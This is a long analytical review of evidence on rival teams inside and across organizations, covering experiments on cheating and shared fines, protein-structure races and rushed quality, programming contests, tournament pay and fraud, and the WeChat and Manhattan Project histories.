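The model has two teams, each with a contestant who does the work and a manager who doesn't. The contestant and manager each say whether they want their team to cheat, and if they disagree, the decision is made at random. The contestants then see what both teams decided and choose their efforts. Cheating makes a contestant's effort twice as effective. The teams divide a prize of 90 units in proportion to their effective efforts, and within each team the contestant keeps two thirds and the manager one third. An audit catches a cheating team 25% of the time.

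In equilibrium, cheating raises a team's share of the prize by 15 units, whatever the other team does. The manager gets 5 of those units, and so should always want to cheat if the contestant pays the whole fine. If the manager pays a third of it, the expected cost to the manager is 5.4 units when the fine is 65 and 4.6 when it is 55, so the manager should want to cheat only at the lower fine.

The contestant's temptation to cheat moves the other way. After allowing for effort, cheating is worth 11.7 units to the contestant if the other team is honest and 8.3 if it cheats. If the contestant pays the whole fine, it loses 16.3 or 13.8 units on average, respectively, so it should be honest. If it pays two thirds, it loses 10.8 or 9.2, so cheating is worthwhile only if the other team is likely enough to be honest. In equilibrium, half the contestants then want to cheat on average.

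Sharing the fine should therefore cut the rate of cheating from 50% to 25% when the fine is 65, but raise it from 50% to 75% when the fine is 55. The effect reverses at a fine of 60.

Wu and Bayer tested this at the University of Adelaide with 248 participants, who played 20 rounds with the same partner against the same rivals. They later added two treatments with a fine of 40, where the predicted backfire was even larger.

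| Fine | Who pays | Predicted cheating | Actual cheating | Contestants | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | Contestant | 50% | 61% | 42% | 80% |
| 65 | Both | 25% | 53% | 50% | 56% |
| 55 | Contestant | 50% | 62% | 45% | 80% |
| 55 | Both | 75% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 40 | Contestant | 50% | 58% | 34% | 86% |
| 40 | Both | 100% | 63% | 51% | 74% |

At the highest fine, sharing reduced cheating by much less than predicted, and only in the last ten rounds, when the estimated reduction was 11 percentage points. If sharing made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

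At a fine of 55, sharing the fine between contestants and managers didn't increase cheating overall, although the model predicted it would. Contestants cheated more when they paid less of the fine, as the model implies. But managers cheated less once they had to pay any of it, even though cheating was still profitable for them, and the two changes canceled out. At a fine of 40, cheating was 5 points higher with sharing, instead of the predicted 50. That difference was small enough to be chance, and most of it came from the early rounds.

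Wu and Bayer conclude that sharing fines isn't risky, even when a sponsor doesn't know whether they are high enough. The results rule out a backfire close to the predicted size, but not a small one. The experiment gave managers and contestants an equal say. In most organizations a manager can overrule an engineer, which makes the manager's temptation matter more and strengthens the case for sharing the penalty.

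Contestants worked hard even when they cheated. Their average effort ranged from 16.5 to 18.9, above the model's prediction of 13.3 to 15, and the gap was largest when both teams cheated. Some responded to a very hard-working rival by working even harder, though they would have earned more by easing off. Contestants who kept the same rival sometimes did this for several rounds, which Wu and Bayer compare to a feud.

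### From minutes to years

Students, packers and callers all misbehaved more when rank or a wider spread rewarded it, so the direction of the effect probably isn't limited to students. Its size depends on the experimenters' choices, such as how much sabotage cost and who could detect it, so neither the 94% from the call centre nor the 61% from Innsbruck is a reliable estimate for a research lab.

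A longer relationship could make rival teams behave better, because each has a reason to help a rival who can return the favor, or worse, because feuds have more time to develop. The groups in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment cooperated while they still had rounds to play, and research teams may expect to work near each other for years. The incentive to help weakens before a promotion that will end the rivalry, or when people plan to leave.

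The stakes in the experiments were also smaller. Most participants could win or lose a few dollars or euros, or at most a day or two's pay. A researcher can gain far more from a promotion, but can lose a career if caught faking a result. Because both the temptation and the penalty are larger for researchers, the experiments don't show whether they would cheat more or less than students.

The packing experiment may be more relevant to research than its task suggests. Rivals distorted quality ratings much more than counts, and a leader comparing two research methods often has to rely on judgments of quality. If the people best qualified to judge are on the rival team, the leader may have to choose between an informed opinion and an impartial one.

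All the participants knew how to do their task, so nobody had to choose between a promising method and an unusual one, or decide whether to report a dead end. A higher score therefore means more output from a known method, not a faster discovery, and the experiments provide no evidence on duplication. Misconduct was also unusually easy to measure, because telephone records showed which calls the callers had skipped. A lab has no similar record of when one team decides not to warn another.

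## What records of research and workplaces show

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They compete to publish first and leave dated records of their work in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these records to test whether competition makes scientists rush and whether rushing makes their work worse. Unlike the participants in most experiments, these scientists spent months or years on each project and had careers at stake.

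### How long to keep working when a rival may publish first

In Hill and Stein's model, two scientists may be pursuing the same project. Each first spends time and money trying to get started, for example by growing a usable protein crystal, and may fail. A scientist who gets started then chooses how long to work before publishing, which Hill and Stein call the maturation period. Each extra month of work improves the result by less than the month before and gives the rival more time to publish first. Neither scientist knows whether the other has started, or when.

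Write m for the maturation period, Q(m) for the quality of the result, and r for the rate at which delay reduces its value. A scientist with no rival stops when

Q′(m)/Q(m) = r,

because at that point another month would add no more in quality than it costs in delay. In the Hill and Stein model, a scientist who may have a rival stops earlier, when

Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + g(w − l) / (Δ[2w − g(w − l)]).

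Here g is the chance that the rival has started, w and l are the shares of the credit for finishing first and second, and Δ is the largest possible gap between the two starting dates. The extra term is the rate at which waiting reduces the scientist's expected credit. It grows when a rival is more likely, when the winner takes more of the credit, and when the rivals start closer together.

Suppose every six months of work removes half the remaining flaws, delay costs 1% a month, and rivals start up to a year apart.

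| Chance that a rival has started | Credit for finishing second | Months of work | Quality, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Not applicable | 21.9 | 92% |
| 50% | None | 12.1 | 75% |
| 90% | None | 7.9 | 60% |
| 90% | Same as for finishing first | 21.9 | 92% |

A sponsor who doesn't care which scientist finishes first would want 21.9 months of work in every case.

The model also predicts that scientists will rush their most important projects the most, and that those projects will suffer most as a result. Scientists invest more in starting a project that promises more recognition, so an important project is more likely to have rivals.

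### Measuring importance, speed and quality

Scientists usually solve a protein's structure by growing crystals of the protein, exposing them to X-rays, and building a model that fits the resulting data. Spending more time on the crystals or the model can improve the result.

Hill and Stein studied 20,434 protein structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. They measured a project's potential by predicting how often scientists would cite it, using only facts available beforehand, such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers about the protein. The prediction is rough and explains about 18% of the variation in citation rank.

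They counted a project as part of a race if another team had already submitted the same or a very similar structure when the first one became public. The archive releases every submission within about a year, so the count includes losing teams that never published. It doesn't include rivals who gave up before submitting, or imaginary rivals that a scientist feared.

They measure speed as the time from collecting the X-ray data to submitting the structure. This leaves out growing the crystals, which can take the longest.

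Quality combines three technical measures: how much detail the X-ray data contain, how well the model fits data that the scientist set aside for checking, and how many of the protein's bond angles are implausible. The archive calculates or checks all three, so scientists can't exaggerate them. The measures also don't depend on whether anyone finds the protein interesting.

Hill and Stein compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. Among ordinary university and company labs, about 6% of the low-potential projects were in a race, and the share was 3.8 percentage points higher for high-potential projects. Scientists finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months (11%) sooner. Those projects were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move a typical structure from the middle of the distribution to about the bottom quarter.

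### Is it the rivalry or the difficulty?

To check whether important proteins are just harder to solve, Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each protein, which strongly predicts quality. The effect of potential shrank by only about 10%. When they compared projects led by the same scientist, the high-potential projects were still about half a standard deviation worse, so the result isn't just due to careless scientists choosing important proteins. In that comparison, the difference in speed was no longer distinguishable from chance.

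These adjustments can't rule out some hidden kind of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural-genomics groups, which are publicly funded to solve a wide variety of protein structures and make the results available. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures in the sample, compared with 83% for ordinary labs, and seem to care much less about being first.

Quality fell with potential in both kinds of lab, but by about 0.4 standard deviations more in ordinary labs. Difficulty alone should have lowered it equally in both. The structural-genomics groups spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins, while ordinary labs spent less time on them, a difference of about four months. For low-potential proteins, where rivals were rare, quality was similar in both.

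This comparison supports a causal reading if potential and hidden difficulty are equally correlated in both kinds of lab. That isn't certain, because the structural-genomics groups tended to choose smaller and less studied proteins. But if their scientists also raced a little, subtracting their results removes part of the effect of competition, so Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a conservative estimate.

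Ordinary labs compete for priority, but they were slower overall than the structural-genomics groups, averaging 1.7 years from data to submission compared with 0.6. Much of the gap is probably time spent writing papers, since ordinary labs usually wait until they have a draft before submitting a structure. A reward for publishing first can therefore speed up work on the most contested projects and still delay the release of results.

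Human proteins provide another test because their medical uses attract more rivals, but by the available measures they are no more complex than other proteins. They were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and Hill and Stein estimate that the extra competition shortened the work by about two months and lowered its quality by 0.2 standard deviations. This estimate assumes that competition is the only reason the quality of work on human proteins differs from that on other proteins. A direct comparison of projects in and out of races showed almost no difference in quality. Hill and Stein attribute this to recorded races being a poor measure of the competition that scientists expect.

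Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists answered questions about imaginary projects. Scientists who expected to publish in a leading journal put the chance of a rival team at 72%, compared with 57% for those who expected a less prominent one. They then told some of the scientists that a rival was very unlikely, and this group planned to spend 17 months on the project. Those told that a rival was very likely planned to spend 11 months.

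Researchers facing a likely rival planned only about 3% fewer quality checks, such as repeating key experiments. They may have been reluctant to admit they would skip checks, or may have planned to do the same checks more hastily. In a wider survey of 8,237 researchers in ten fields, those facing a likely rival planned to spend less time on the work in every field and to do fewer checks in most. Random assignment makes these comparisons more reliable than those from the archive, but they measure only intentions, and fewer than one in ten of the researchers contacted for the wider survey completed it.

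### Paying twice for the same result

A rushed result isn't necessarily wasteful. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, who published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species in 1960. If Sibley had feared a rival and published a year earlier with half as many species, someone else could have added the rest without repeating any work.

Improving a protein structure usually means growing new crystals and starting almost from scratch. Suppose a careful team needs a year to produce a good structure, and a hurried team produces a poor one in six months. Another team then still needs a year to produce the good structure, so the two teams spend 18 months on work that one team could have done in 12.

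The difference in quality can limit what a structure is useful for. By one published standard, about 35% of the ordinary labs' structures were too coarse for designing drugs, though many were good enough for understanding what the protein does. Later versions made up about three quarters of the quality loss that Hill and Stein attribute to racing, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average.

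To estimate the cost, they counted the repeated structures in the archive and multiplied by the cost of solving one.

| Repeats counted | Number | At $80,000 each | At $120,000 each | At $160,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54,816 | $4.4 billion | $6.6 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Only those that pass the strictest test of improvement | 18,963 | $1.5 billion | $2.3 billion | $3.0 billion |

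This gives the range of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive's founding in 1971. The lower half of the range is more convincing as a cost of rushing, because the highest figures include repeats that didn't improve the structure. Even the lowest figure is right only if a more careful first team would have made the repeat unnecessary. But the estimate leaves out the cost to drug developers and others of waiting years for a better structure.

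In this case, the scientists finished the first version a few months sooner by working less carefully, and as a result their funders later paid for another.

### What second place is worth

The model's predictions depend on how much credit the loser gets. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this using 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which the losing team had submitted its structure before the winner's became public.

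In one race, teams at the University of California, Irvine and Leiden University studied how the same two proteins fit together. The Leiden team collected its data seven months before the Irvine team but submitted its structure a week later. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the less prominent *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

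Losing teams were on average only 2.6% less likely to publish, but nearly 20% less likely to publish in a top-ten journal. Their papers received 21% fewer citations, so the loser got about 44% of the two papers' combined total. Most of the difference in citations came from the journal each paper appeared in.

This design separates the reward for being first from the quality of the work better than comparing famous and obscure papers would, because both teams had finished nearly the same project and the stronger team sometimes lost. But the results apply to close finishes, and a team that loses earlier has more chance to change its project. Teams that lost after collecting their data but before submitting took 1.4 years longer to submit than teams that lost later, and often added structures or studied the protein's function in more detail.

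The loss also affected careers. Scientists on losing teams were about 6% less likely to be submitting structures five years later, and their later work received 20% fewer citations. For novices, the drop was 34%.

The winner's share of citations also depended on its reputation. When a highly regarded lab beat a little-known one, it received 65% of the citations, but when the little-known lab won, it received only 46%. A leader who divides credit between two teams could make the same mistake by assuming the better-known team did the more important work.

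In a survey of 822 structural biologists, the average respondent put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, when the actual rate was about 3%. Respondents also overestimated the effect of losing on citations, expecting the loser to get 59% fewer than the winner.

These beliefs make a large difference in the maturation model. Suppose the chance that a rival has started is 50%. With no credit for second place, the scientist in the earlier example worked for 12.1 months. If the loser gets 44% of the credit, the scientist works for 18.9 months and reaches 89% of the best possible quality. But a scientist who expects the loser to get 59% less credit than the winner stops after 15.1 months and reaches only 83%. A sponsor might therefore reduce rushing just by telling its teams accurately how much credit second place earns.

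### More rivals and the best result

The protein records show how scientists respond to a likely rival, but not how the number of rivals affects the best result. The TopCoder programming contests that Boudreau and colleagues studied are better suited to that question. The platform divided contestants into "rooms" of up to 20 people, who competed for prizes mainly within their own room. From 2004 it assigned people to rooms at random.

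Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems. The available points fell as time passed, and automatic tests checked whether each program worked, so the scores rewarded both speed and accuracy.

Scores fell at every level of performance as the number of rivals increased, but the best score in the room fell less than the others.

Adding rivals reduced effort but produced more attempts, and which effect mattered more depended on the problem. Boudreau and colleagues treated a problem as more uncertain if it drew on more areas of knowledge, such as both graph theory and text processing. Adding rivals lowered the best score on problems with an established method but raised it on highly uncertain ones, partly because extra attempts were more valuable there and partly because the extra rivals discouraged people less.

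Random assignment makes it unlikely that stronger contestants or harder problems explain these results. The evidence on effort is less direct, because Boudreau and colleagues inferred effort from scores and didn't observe it. The problems also involved less uncertainty than research does, since each had a solution that a programmer could write in 75 minutes.

Contestants had little room to cut corners. After the programming stage, they could inspect a rival's code and propose a test to break it. A successful challenger gained 50 points and the rival lost all the points for that problem, while an unsuccessful challenger lost 25. Rivals can be useful auditors here because an automatic test settles who is right. The vegetable packers scored each other's baskets without such a test, and they marked each other down.

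A fall in the average still matters to a sponsor that uses everyone's results. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) give the example of sales managers, who may run a contest to increase total sales.

### Help, risk and fraud inside companies

Records of sabotage between colleagues are scarce outside sport because people hide it. It is easier to ask employees how much they help each other. Drago and Garvey surveyed Australian employees for *Incentives for Helping on the Job* (1998) and found that people helped their colleagues less when rewards depended on relative performance.

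Lazear's model of sabotage implies this result, and the people in the survey were coworkers, unlike the rival biologists. But the employers chose their own reward schemes, and some may have relied on promotion contests because their employees worked separately and needed little help. The survey therefore supports the predicted link between promotion incentives and helping, but it doesn't show how much an employer would gain by changing its incentives.

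Other studies look at the top of the company, where senior managers compete to become chief executive. They measure the prize spread by the gap between the chief executive's pay and the pay of managers one level below. Kini and Williams (2012), in *Tournament Incentives, Firm Risk, and Corporate Policies*, found that firms with larger gaps took more risk and spent more on research and development. Shen and Zhang (2018), in *Tournament Incentives and Firm Innovation*, reported that larger gaps went with more innovation, as measured by patents.

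Larger gaps are also associated with more misconduct. In *Tournament Incentives and Corporate Fraud*, Haß, Müller and Vergauwe (2015) found that firms with strong tournament incentives were more likely to commit fraud. They suggest that ranking gives managers a reason to manipulate their results, and that a large prize for the winner encourages them to take risks.

The two sets of findings are compatible, since a manager hoping for promotion could gain from a successful new product or from false accounts. Both are hard to interpret, because a fast-growing firm may pay its chief executive more, invest more in research and have more opportunities for fraud even if nobody is thinking about promotion. Statistical adjustments can reduce this problem but can't substitute for a random change in pay. Researchers also see only the fraud that someone uncovers. A manager's chance of promotion may depend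 on an outside candidate or the board's preferences as much as on a contest with colleagues.

### From rival labs to teams with one sponsor

Most of these records, including the most detailed ones on research quality, cover rivals in different organizations. A single organizer, TopCoder, ran its contests, but the contestants were independent programmers. The employee survey and the studies of executives cover people inside one organization, but they don't measure how well competing research teams did their work.

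The finding most likely to apply to rival teams in one organization is that people finish work too early when a rival may take most of the reward. Hill and Stein name conditions for this that don't depend on who employs the rivals. Finishing second must bring a much smaller reward, and quality must come from steady work instead of a sudden breakthrough. Testing and refining a known method meets the second condition, but searching for a new idea often doesn't. A team can't improve its chance of a breakthrough just by checking its work for longer.

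Rushing could be worse inside one organization. Two teams in the same lab may know they are rivals, while a biologist only suspects that a rival exists. Their leader may also have started them within a few months of each other. Suppose each team in the earlier example is certain that it has a rival, and they start up to six months apart. If only the first to finish gets a reward, the model predicts that each team will stop after about 4.4 months, at 40% of the best possible quality. If the first gets 60% of the reward and the other gets 40%, it predicts that they will work for 11.2 months and reach 73% of the best possible quality.

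The loser's 44% share of the citations, by contrast, doesn't apply to rival teams within one organization. Editors and readers determine that share, while a lab leader can choose how to split the reward or make it depend on passing a quality check. A promotion is harder to divide, so a team that loses one may lose more than a biologist who publishes second.

Extra attempts on uncertain problems should also help within one organization, because the benefit comes from variation in the results, whoever employs the contestants. The best number of teams will be smaller than in an open contest if the sponsor has to pay for every attempt. Repair costs may also be lower inside one lab, because the leader can give a second team the first team's data, code or materials. But sharing doesn't help when the materials themselves are flawed, as with a poor crystal.

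A single sponsor can also stop a race partway through. In the early days of structural biology, scientists who had grown crystals of a protein announced it, and others usually left them to solve the structure. Rivals still competed to grow the crystals, a step where success was uncertain and another attempt was useful, but the winner could then work carefully. The custom broke down as the field grew and the number of unsolved structures shrank.

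A lab leader could enforce a similar rule by funding several teams until one has a working method, then giving that team the sole right to finish it and moving the others to different problems. The rule works best when most of the uncertainty comes early. It would have suited Klein's radar programs poorly, because much of the trouble in them appeared late.

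## Company and project histories

Tencent, the Chinese internet company behind the messaging apps QQ and WeChat, had its own teams compete against each other and then chose not to end the competition. *What Enables a Chinese Firm to Create New-to-the-World Innovations?* (Murmann and Zhu, 2021) reconstructs the competition from hundreds of published sources and interviews with four Tencent managers.

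### Three teams and one market

In 2010 Tencent's main product for phones was Mobile QQ, a messaging app built for older handsets. Smartphones were spreading, and Sina Weibo, a service similar to Twitter, was drawing users away. Tencent's executives set aside their concerns about duplication and let three teams develop smartphone messaging apps at the same time.

| Team | Location | Approach | Budget |
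|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile QQ | Shenzhen, wireless division | Adapt the existing app | Reportedly unlimited |
| QQ Address Book | Chengdu, wireless division | Combine messaging with a phone book | Reportedly unlimited |
| WeChat | Guangzhou, central research division | Build a new app for smartphones only | ¥100 million (about $15 million) |

The WeChat team had about ten members and normally worked on email. Its leader, Allen Zhang, had noticed how fast a foreign app called Kik Messenger was growing, and asked Tencent's chief executive for permission to build something similar. The team started work in November 2010 and released WeChat two months later.

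At first the teams shared little except basic technology from the research division and a company-wide system for exchanging knowledge. Each promoted its own app and made its own arrangements with the phone networks. Under the executives' rule, the app that did best in the market would get the company's resources.

QQ Address Book attracted few early users, so the executives stopped its wider release. But it may not have had a fair trial. Murmann and Zhu report that the wireless division held it back to protect the money it earned from apps for older phones through its deals with the phone networks. This is a reason to develop a new approach outside the division it threatens, whether or not the teams compete for a reward.

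From March 2011 the executives pushed the two remaining teams to cooperate as well as compete. The Mobile QQ team let WeChat copy its most popular features and use its location technology, and could use WeChat's technology in return. In June, after WeChat's user numbers jumped, the executives ordered the Mobile QQ team to promote WeChat to its own users. When the phone networks cut off WeChat's access because its free messages threatened their revenue, the wireless division helped the WeChat team make its case to the government.

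WeChat's later growth is a poor measure of which app people would have chosen on their own, because WeChat had help from Mobile QQ by then. Its first few months are better evidence, because it gained users quickly without that help.

Most of the losers stayed at Tencent. The QQ Address Book team joined WeChat in 2013, and its app returned a year later as a tool for phone calls. Many people also moved from Mobile QQ to WeChat, which by 2015 had recruited about 60% of its staff from inside the company. Losing the race probably hurt an engineer much less than losing a promotion would have.

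In May 2014 Tencent's executives made WeChat a separate division and kept both WeChat and QQ on the market as rivals. Surveys of Chinese phone users measured how many had used each app in the previous six months.

| | Mobile QQ | WeChat |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 (estimated from a graph) | 85% | 63% |
| Spring 2014 | 78% | 65% |
| Late 2015 | 90% | 82% |
| December 2016 | 87% | 96% |

Mobile QQ had reached more than 99% at the end of 2011. WeChat took some of Mobile QQ users' time and attention, so WeChat's size overstates what Tencent gained from the race. But Mobile QQ recovered after 2014 by aiming at younger users and adding its own features. Outside rivals never came close to either app.

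### Speed, copying and visible faults

The WeChat team released 44 versions in its first year, far more than the six or seven that Murmann and Zhu count for competitors such as Viber and Facebook Messenger. The speed came partly from a daily routine in which developers finished a new version every evening, Zhang reviewed it that night, and a new list of changes was ready by morning. Rivalry with Mobile QQ may have encouraged this pace, but so may competition from dozens of outside rivals, and we can't tell from the history how much each contributed.

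Both surviving teams built many of the same features, sometimes by copying and sometimes independently. The executives accepted this obvious duplication. Its cost was small compared with the value of keeping users, although nobody has published a figure for it.

The history contains little about corner-cutting. Users quickly punished faults they could see. One new version of Mobile QQ received 50,000 bad reviews on its release day. But users can't easily see weak security or careless handling of their data, so a sponsor that lets the market choose still has to check for hidden faults itself.

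The case shows that a company can let its own products compete in public and do very well, but it is much weaker evidence that competition between the teams was the reason. Zhang proposed WeChat after seeing a foreign app succeed, and might have done so without any internal rival. Permission to try a second approach may have mattered more than the reward for winning. Murmann and Zhu also credit Tencent's leaders and the network effect, which makes a messaging app more useful as more people join.

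### The cost of closed-off teams

By 2018 Tencent's executives wanted less internal rivalry. The company was moving into cloud computing and artificial intelligence, where different products can use the same data and software. That autumn it cut its business groups from seven to six. Caixin Global's *Tencent Focuses on Cloud, WeChat With Major Overhaul* (2018) called this the company's first major restructuring in six years.

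*Tencent seeks to kill silo culture that gave it WeChat*, by Chen and Deng, describes an internal meeting that November. Internal competition, which Tencent staff called "horse racing", had left teams reluctant or unable to share data, ideas and even code. The chief operating officer, Mark Ren, told the meeting that groups could no longer just do their own thing. Dowson Tong, who ran the new cloud group, admitted that cooperation was difficult and gave the company three to five years to achieve it.

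In January 2019 Tencent set up a committee to combine research from different businesses, according to TechNode (2019). Five months later a commentator in Caixin Global's *Why Tencent Wants a Lift in Corporate Cloud Customers* (2019) still described WeChat as too independent and thought the effects of working with it were untested.

These reports are good evidence that Tencent's leaders saw a problem, because executives rarely gain by criticizing the culture behind their best-known success. They don't show how much the problem harmed the company. In the second half of 2018 Tencent had 11.8% of China's cloud market and Alibaba had 42.9%, but some of that gap may be because Tencent set up its cloud unit nearly two years after Alibaba did.

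The reports also seem to conflict with Murmann and Zhu, who describe a company rule requiring units to share basic software. Both accounts could be accurate. The two messaging teams shared technology while top executives watched them closely and ordered them to cooperate. A written rule may have led to much less sharing among dozens of teams that the executives weren't watching.

Tencent was still reorganizing seven years later. In December 2025 it created separate units for AI infrastructure, AI data and its data computing platform, according to CIW's *Tencent's AI gamble runs through WeChat*.

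### Competition, cooperation and Tencent's own staff

*Competition and Cooperation* (Fu, Yip and colleagues, 2026), a chapter in a book about Tencent, gives a more favorable assessment. They credit the company's innovations to a changing mix of internal competition and cooperation, which they call "coopetition". Their examples include WeChat and the game *Honor of Kings*. In their view, this mix grew out of a culture that gave teams autonomy and tolerated risk, and was not designed by executives.

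Murmann and Zhu give the executives a larger role. Zhang asked to build WeChat, which fits the idea of a bottom-up process, but the executives approved the project, decided which app to stop and ordered the teams to help each other. An organization that copied only the teams' autonomy would leave out the executives' part in the process.

Lead author Xiaolan Fu had earlier presented interim results from a survey of Tencent employees. Fu (2023), in *Innovation in the Platform Economy*, linked the answers of 1,344 people to company records and patent data. Cooperation between teams was associated with higher-quality innovation, but competition between teams had no significant effect on quality.

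This result is surprising for a company famous for horse racing, but the survey isn't conclusive. Only 6.6% of the 30,000 employees contacted gave usable answers, and people who like working with others may simply produce better work. If nearly everyone at Tencent faces some internal competition, comparing employees with each other may also miss an effect they all share.

Fu also found that employees who moved between teams applied for more patents, especially if they chose to move, but very frequent moves were associated with fewer applications. If the moves caused the increase, a sponsor can recover part of what it spent on a losing team by letting the team's members take their knowledge to other teams.

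### When to keep overlapping units

Julian Birkinshaw studied internal competition in ten companies and published the results in 2001. According to Murmann and Zhu's summary, he found that several units working on the same problem can challenge accepted ideas, make the company more flexible and motivate each other. They can also duplicate work, confuse customers and fight over resources.

Birkinshaw and Mats Lingblad later studied when such overlap lasts. In *Intrafirm Competition and Charter Evolution in the Multibusiness Firm*, they define a unit's charter as the products, markets and technologies it is responsible for, and internal competition as the overlap between two charters.

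In one of their two models, coexistence, charters are fairly fixed, and a company keeps both units because they serve different parts of the market and are cheaper to run together than as separate firms. Overlap can also arise while charters are still changing. Citing this work, Murmann and Zhu say that internal competition is most useful when the market and the technology are very uncertain, as they often are when a type of product is new.

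Tencent moved from the second situation to the first. In 2010 nobody knew what a smartphone messenger should do, and an email team was free to build one. By 2014 executives knew much more, and they told the two surviving teams to develop in different directions. QQ Address Book had neither many users nor a distinct purpose, so its team joined WeChat.

The separation was never complete. If 96% of people used WeChat and 87% used Mobile QQ, at least about 83% must have used both. The apps differed more in what people used them for than in who used them, and Tencent kept paying two sets of engineers to build similar features.

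Other companies stop duplicating work earlier. Samsung had several units develop competing technologies but picked one before launch. Microsoft dropped MSN Messenger after it bought Skype. A company that sells physical products has more reason to choose early, since building a second factory costs far more than releasing a second app.

The argument for coexistence is weak for anything that only the organization will use, because two methods of making the same component don't attract different customers. Once the sponsor knows which method is better, it should normally merge the teams, unless it needs the other method as a backup or can combine the two methods.

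### Parallel methods for the atomic bomb

The US atomic bomb program combined its methods, though its leaders hadn't planned to. Nelson cited the program in 1959 to argue for parallel work, and the program remains one of the best-known examples of it.

A bomb needed either uranium-235, which is very hard to separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, which forms inside a nuclear reactor. By Scherer's count, the program at first supported five methods of making bomb material. In May 1942 its leaders expected each to cost about $100 million. The Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices* lists four methods for that month: gaseous diffusion, centrifuges and electromagnetic separation for uranium, and a reactor for plutonium. The count depends on which methods one treats as separate.

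Scherer notes that the rankings changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Most of the changes below come from Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

| Date | How the program's leaders and advisers ranked the methods |
|---|---|
| December 1941 | Gaseous diffusion and centrifuges look best |
| May 1942 | No method is clearly ahead |
| Autumn 1942 | Electromagnetic separation leads |
| Mid-November 1942 | Centrifuges are out, and gaseous diffusion ranks below electromagnetic separation and the first reactor |
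| Early December 1942 | A review puts gaseous diffusion first and doubts electromagnetic separation |

In May, James Conant, one of the program's scientific leaders, had argued against choosing a method yet. He said the methods looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays could make one take six months or a year longer than another, so dropping one then might mean unknowingly betting on "the slower horse." *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes his argument.

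In autumn 1942, one committee considered backing only electromagnetic separation, but Conant talked it out of the idea. The December 10 Minutes of the Military Policy Committee (1942) show that all three surviving methods went ahead. A committee report from about that time, now in the National Security Archive, put the cost at $150 million for a diffusion plant, $100 million for reactors and $10 million for a small electromagnetic plant.

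The decision looked doubtful by the spring of 1944, when neither uranium method was enriching the metal enough for a bomb. In June Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, suggested adding thermal diffusion, which the program had passed over and the Navy had continued to study. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but the other plants could use its output as their starting material. By April 1945 the program's engineers had confirmed that the best sequence was thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation.

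Here, several methods that were too weak on their own worked well in sequence. This differs from the simplest numerical case for parallel work, in which one success makes the other approaches redundant. A sponsor that had closed all but the leading project could not have combined the methods.

A backup design also made the plutonium usable in a bomb. The laboratory's preferred design fired one piece of material into another, and tests in 1944 showed that this would not work with plutonium. A small group had been studying a design that used explosives to crush a plutonium core. Oppenheimer reorganized the whole laboratory around that design within two weeks.

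The history of the Manhattan Project strongly supports funding several methods when early rankings of them are unreliable and delay is extremely harmful. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said that time mattered more than money.

It is much harder to learn from the program about rivalry for rewards. Institutions did compete for support. Scientists knew that the November meetings would decide which methods survived, and the historians at Atomic Archive think "keen competition" made the work more urgent. Ernest Lawrence, who led the electromagnetic project, made an impassioned appeal to the review committee. But the scientists already believed they were racing Nazi Germany, so nobody can tell how much harder they worked because of their rivalry with each other.

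Effort alone did not decide the result. The centrifuge was dropped because vibration kept breaking its parts. The idea was sound but wasn't ready in time, and poorer countries later came to prefer the method.

### Rivalry without different approaches

Microsoft's former system for ranking employees is close to the opposite case. It made people compete for rewards but wasn't a way to try different solutions to a problem. Managers rated employees relative to one another. Those at the top received bonuses and promotions, while those at the bottom often feared for their jobs.

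One Microsoft engineer described two behaviors to a journalist that fit the theory of sabotage. The engineer said that people openly sabotaged each other's work, and that a quieter tactic was to withhold enough information to keep colleagues from getting ahead in the rankings.

Testimony like this shows that at least some employees understood the incentive and say they saw people act on it. We can't tell from it how many people did, or how much worse Microsoft's products were as a result. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk, and journalists explaining a company's decline are more likely to quote them.

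Some commentators partly blamed Microsoft's system of ranking employees for the company's troubles after 2000. Microsoft also fell behind in smartphones and internet search in those years, which could have happened under any pay system. It dropped the rankings in November 2013, but comparing the years before and after would be hard to interpret because Satya Nadella became chief executive three months later and changed much else.

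No public study appears to compare Microsoft groups with and without the rankings. The closest data come from the Australian survey about helping colleagues, which covered other employers.

Tencent's WeChat team competed hard with the company's Mobile QQ team, but Tencent exempted the WeChat team's members from performance reviews for the first three years. An organization can therefore have rival teams without ranking the people in them.

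### The races nobody writes up

WeChat and the atomic bomb are famous because they succeeded. Histories that cover mostly successful projects make a risky practice look better than it is, a problem known as survivorship bias.

Suppose 100 companies run internal races and 100 similar companies don't. Eight of the companies with races produce a famous product, compared with five of the others. But 30 of the companies with races suffer a damaging internal conflict, compared with ten of the others. Someone who reads only about the 13 famous products will see that most came from races but won't learn about the 40 conflicts.

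Tencent's secrecy shows how the bias arises. The company hid the race from outsiders because the outcome was so uncertain that it feared a fall in its share price. Executives began to talk about the race only in 2015, when WeChat had clearly succeeded. Two of Murmann and Zhu's four interviewees worked on WeChat. Murmann and Zhu checked the interviews against other sources, but many of those also date from after WeChat's victory. Fu likewise chose to study Tencent because it was successful.

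Lenfle notes that highly innovative projects are usually confidential, which is one reason to study historical cases such as the atomic bomb. Historical cases solve the access problem, but they are still a biased sample because historians have paid more attention to the bomb than to secret projects that produced nothing. Scherer found no systematic evidence on how widely organizations use parallel approaches, so nobody knows how often these approaches fail.

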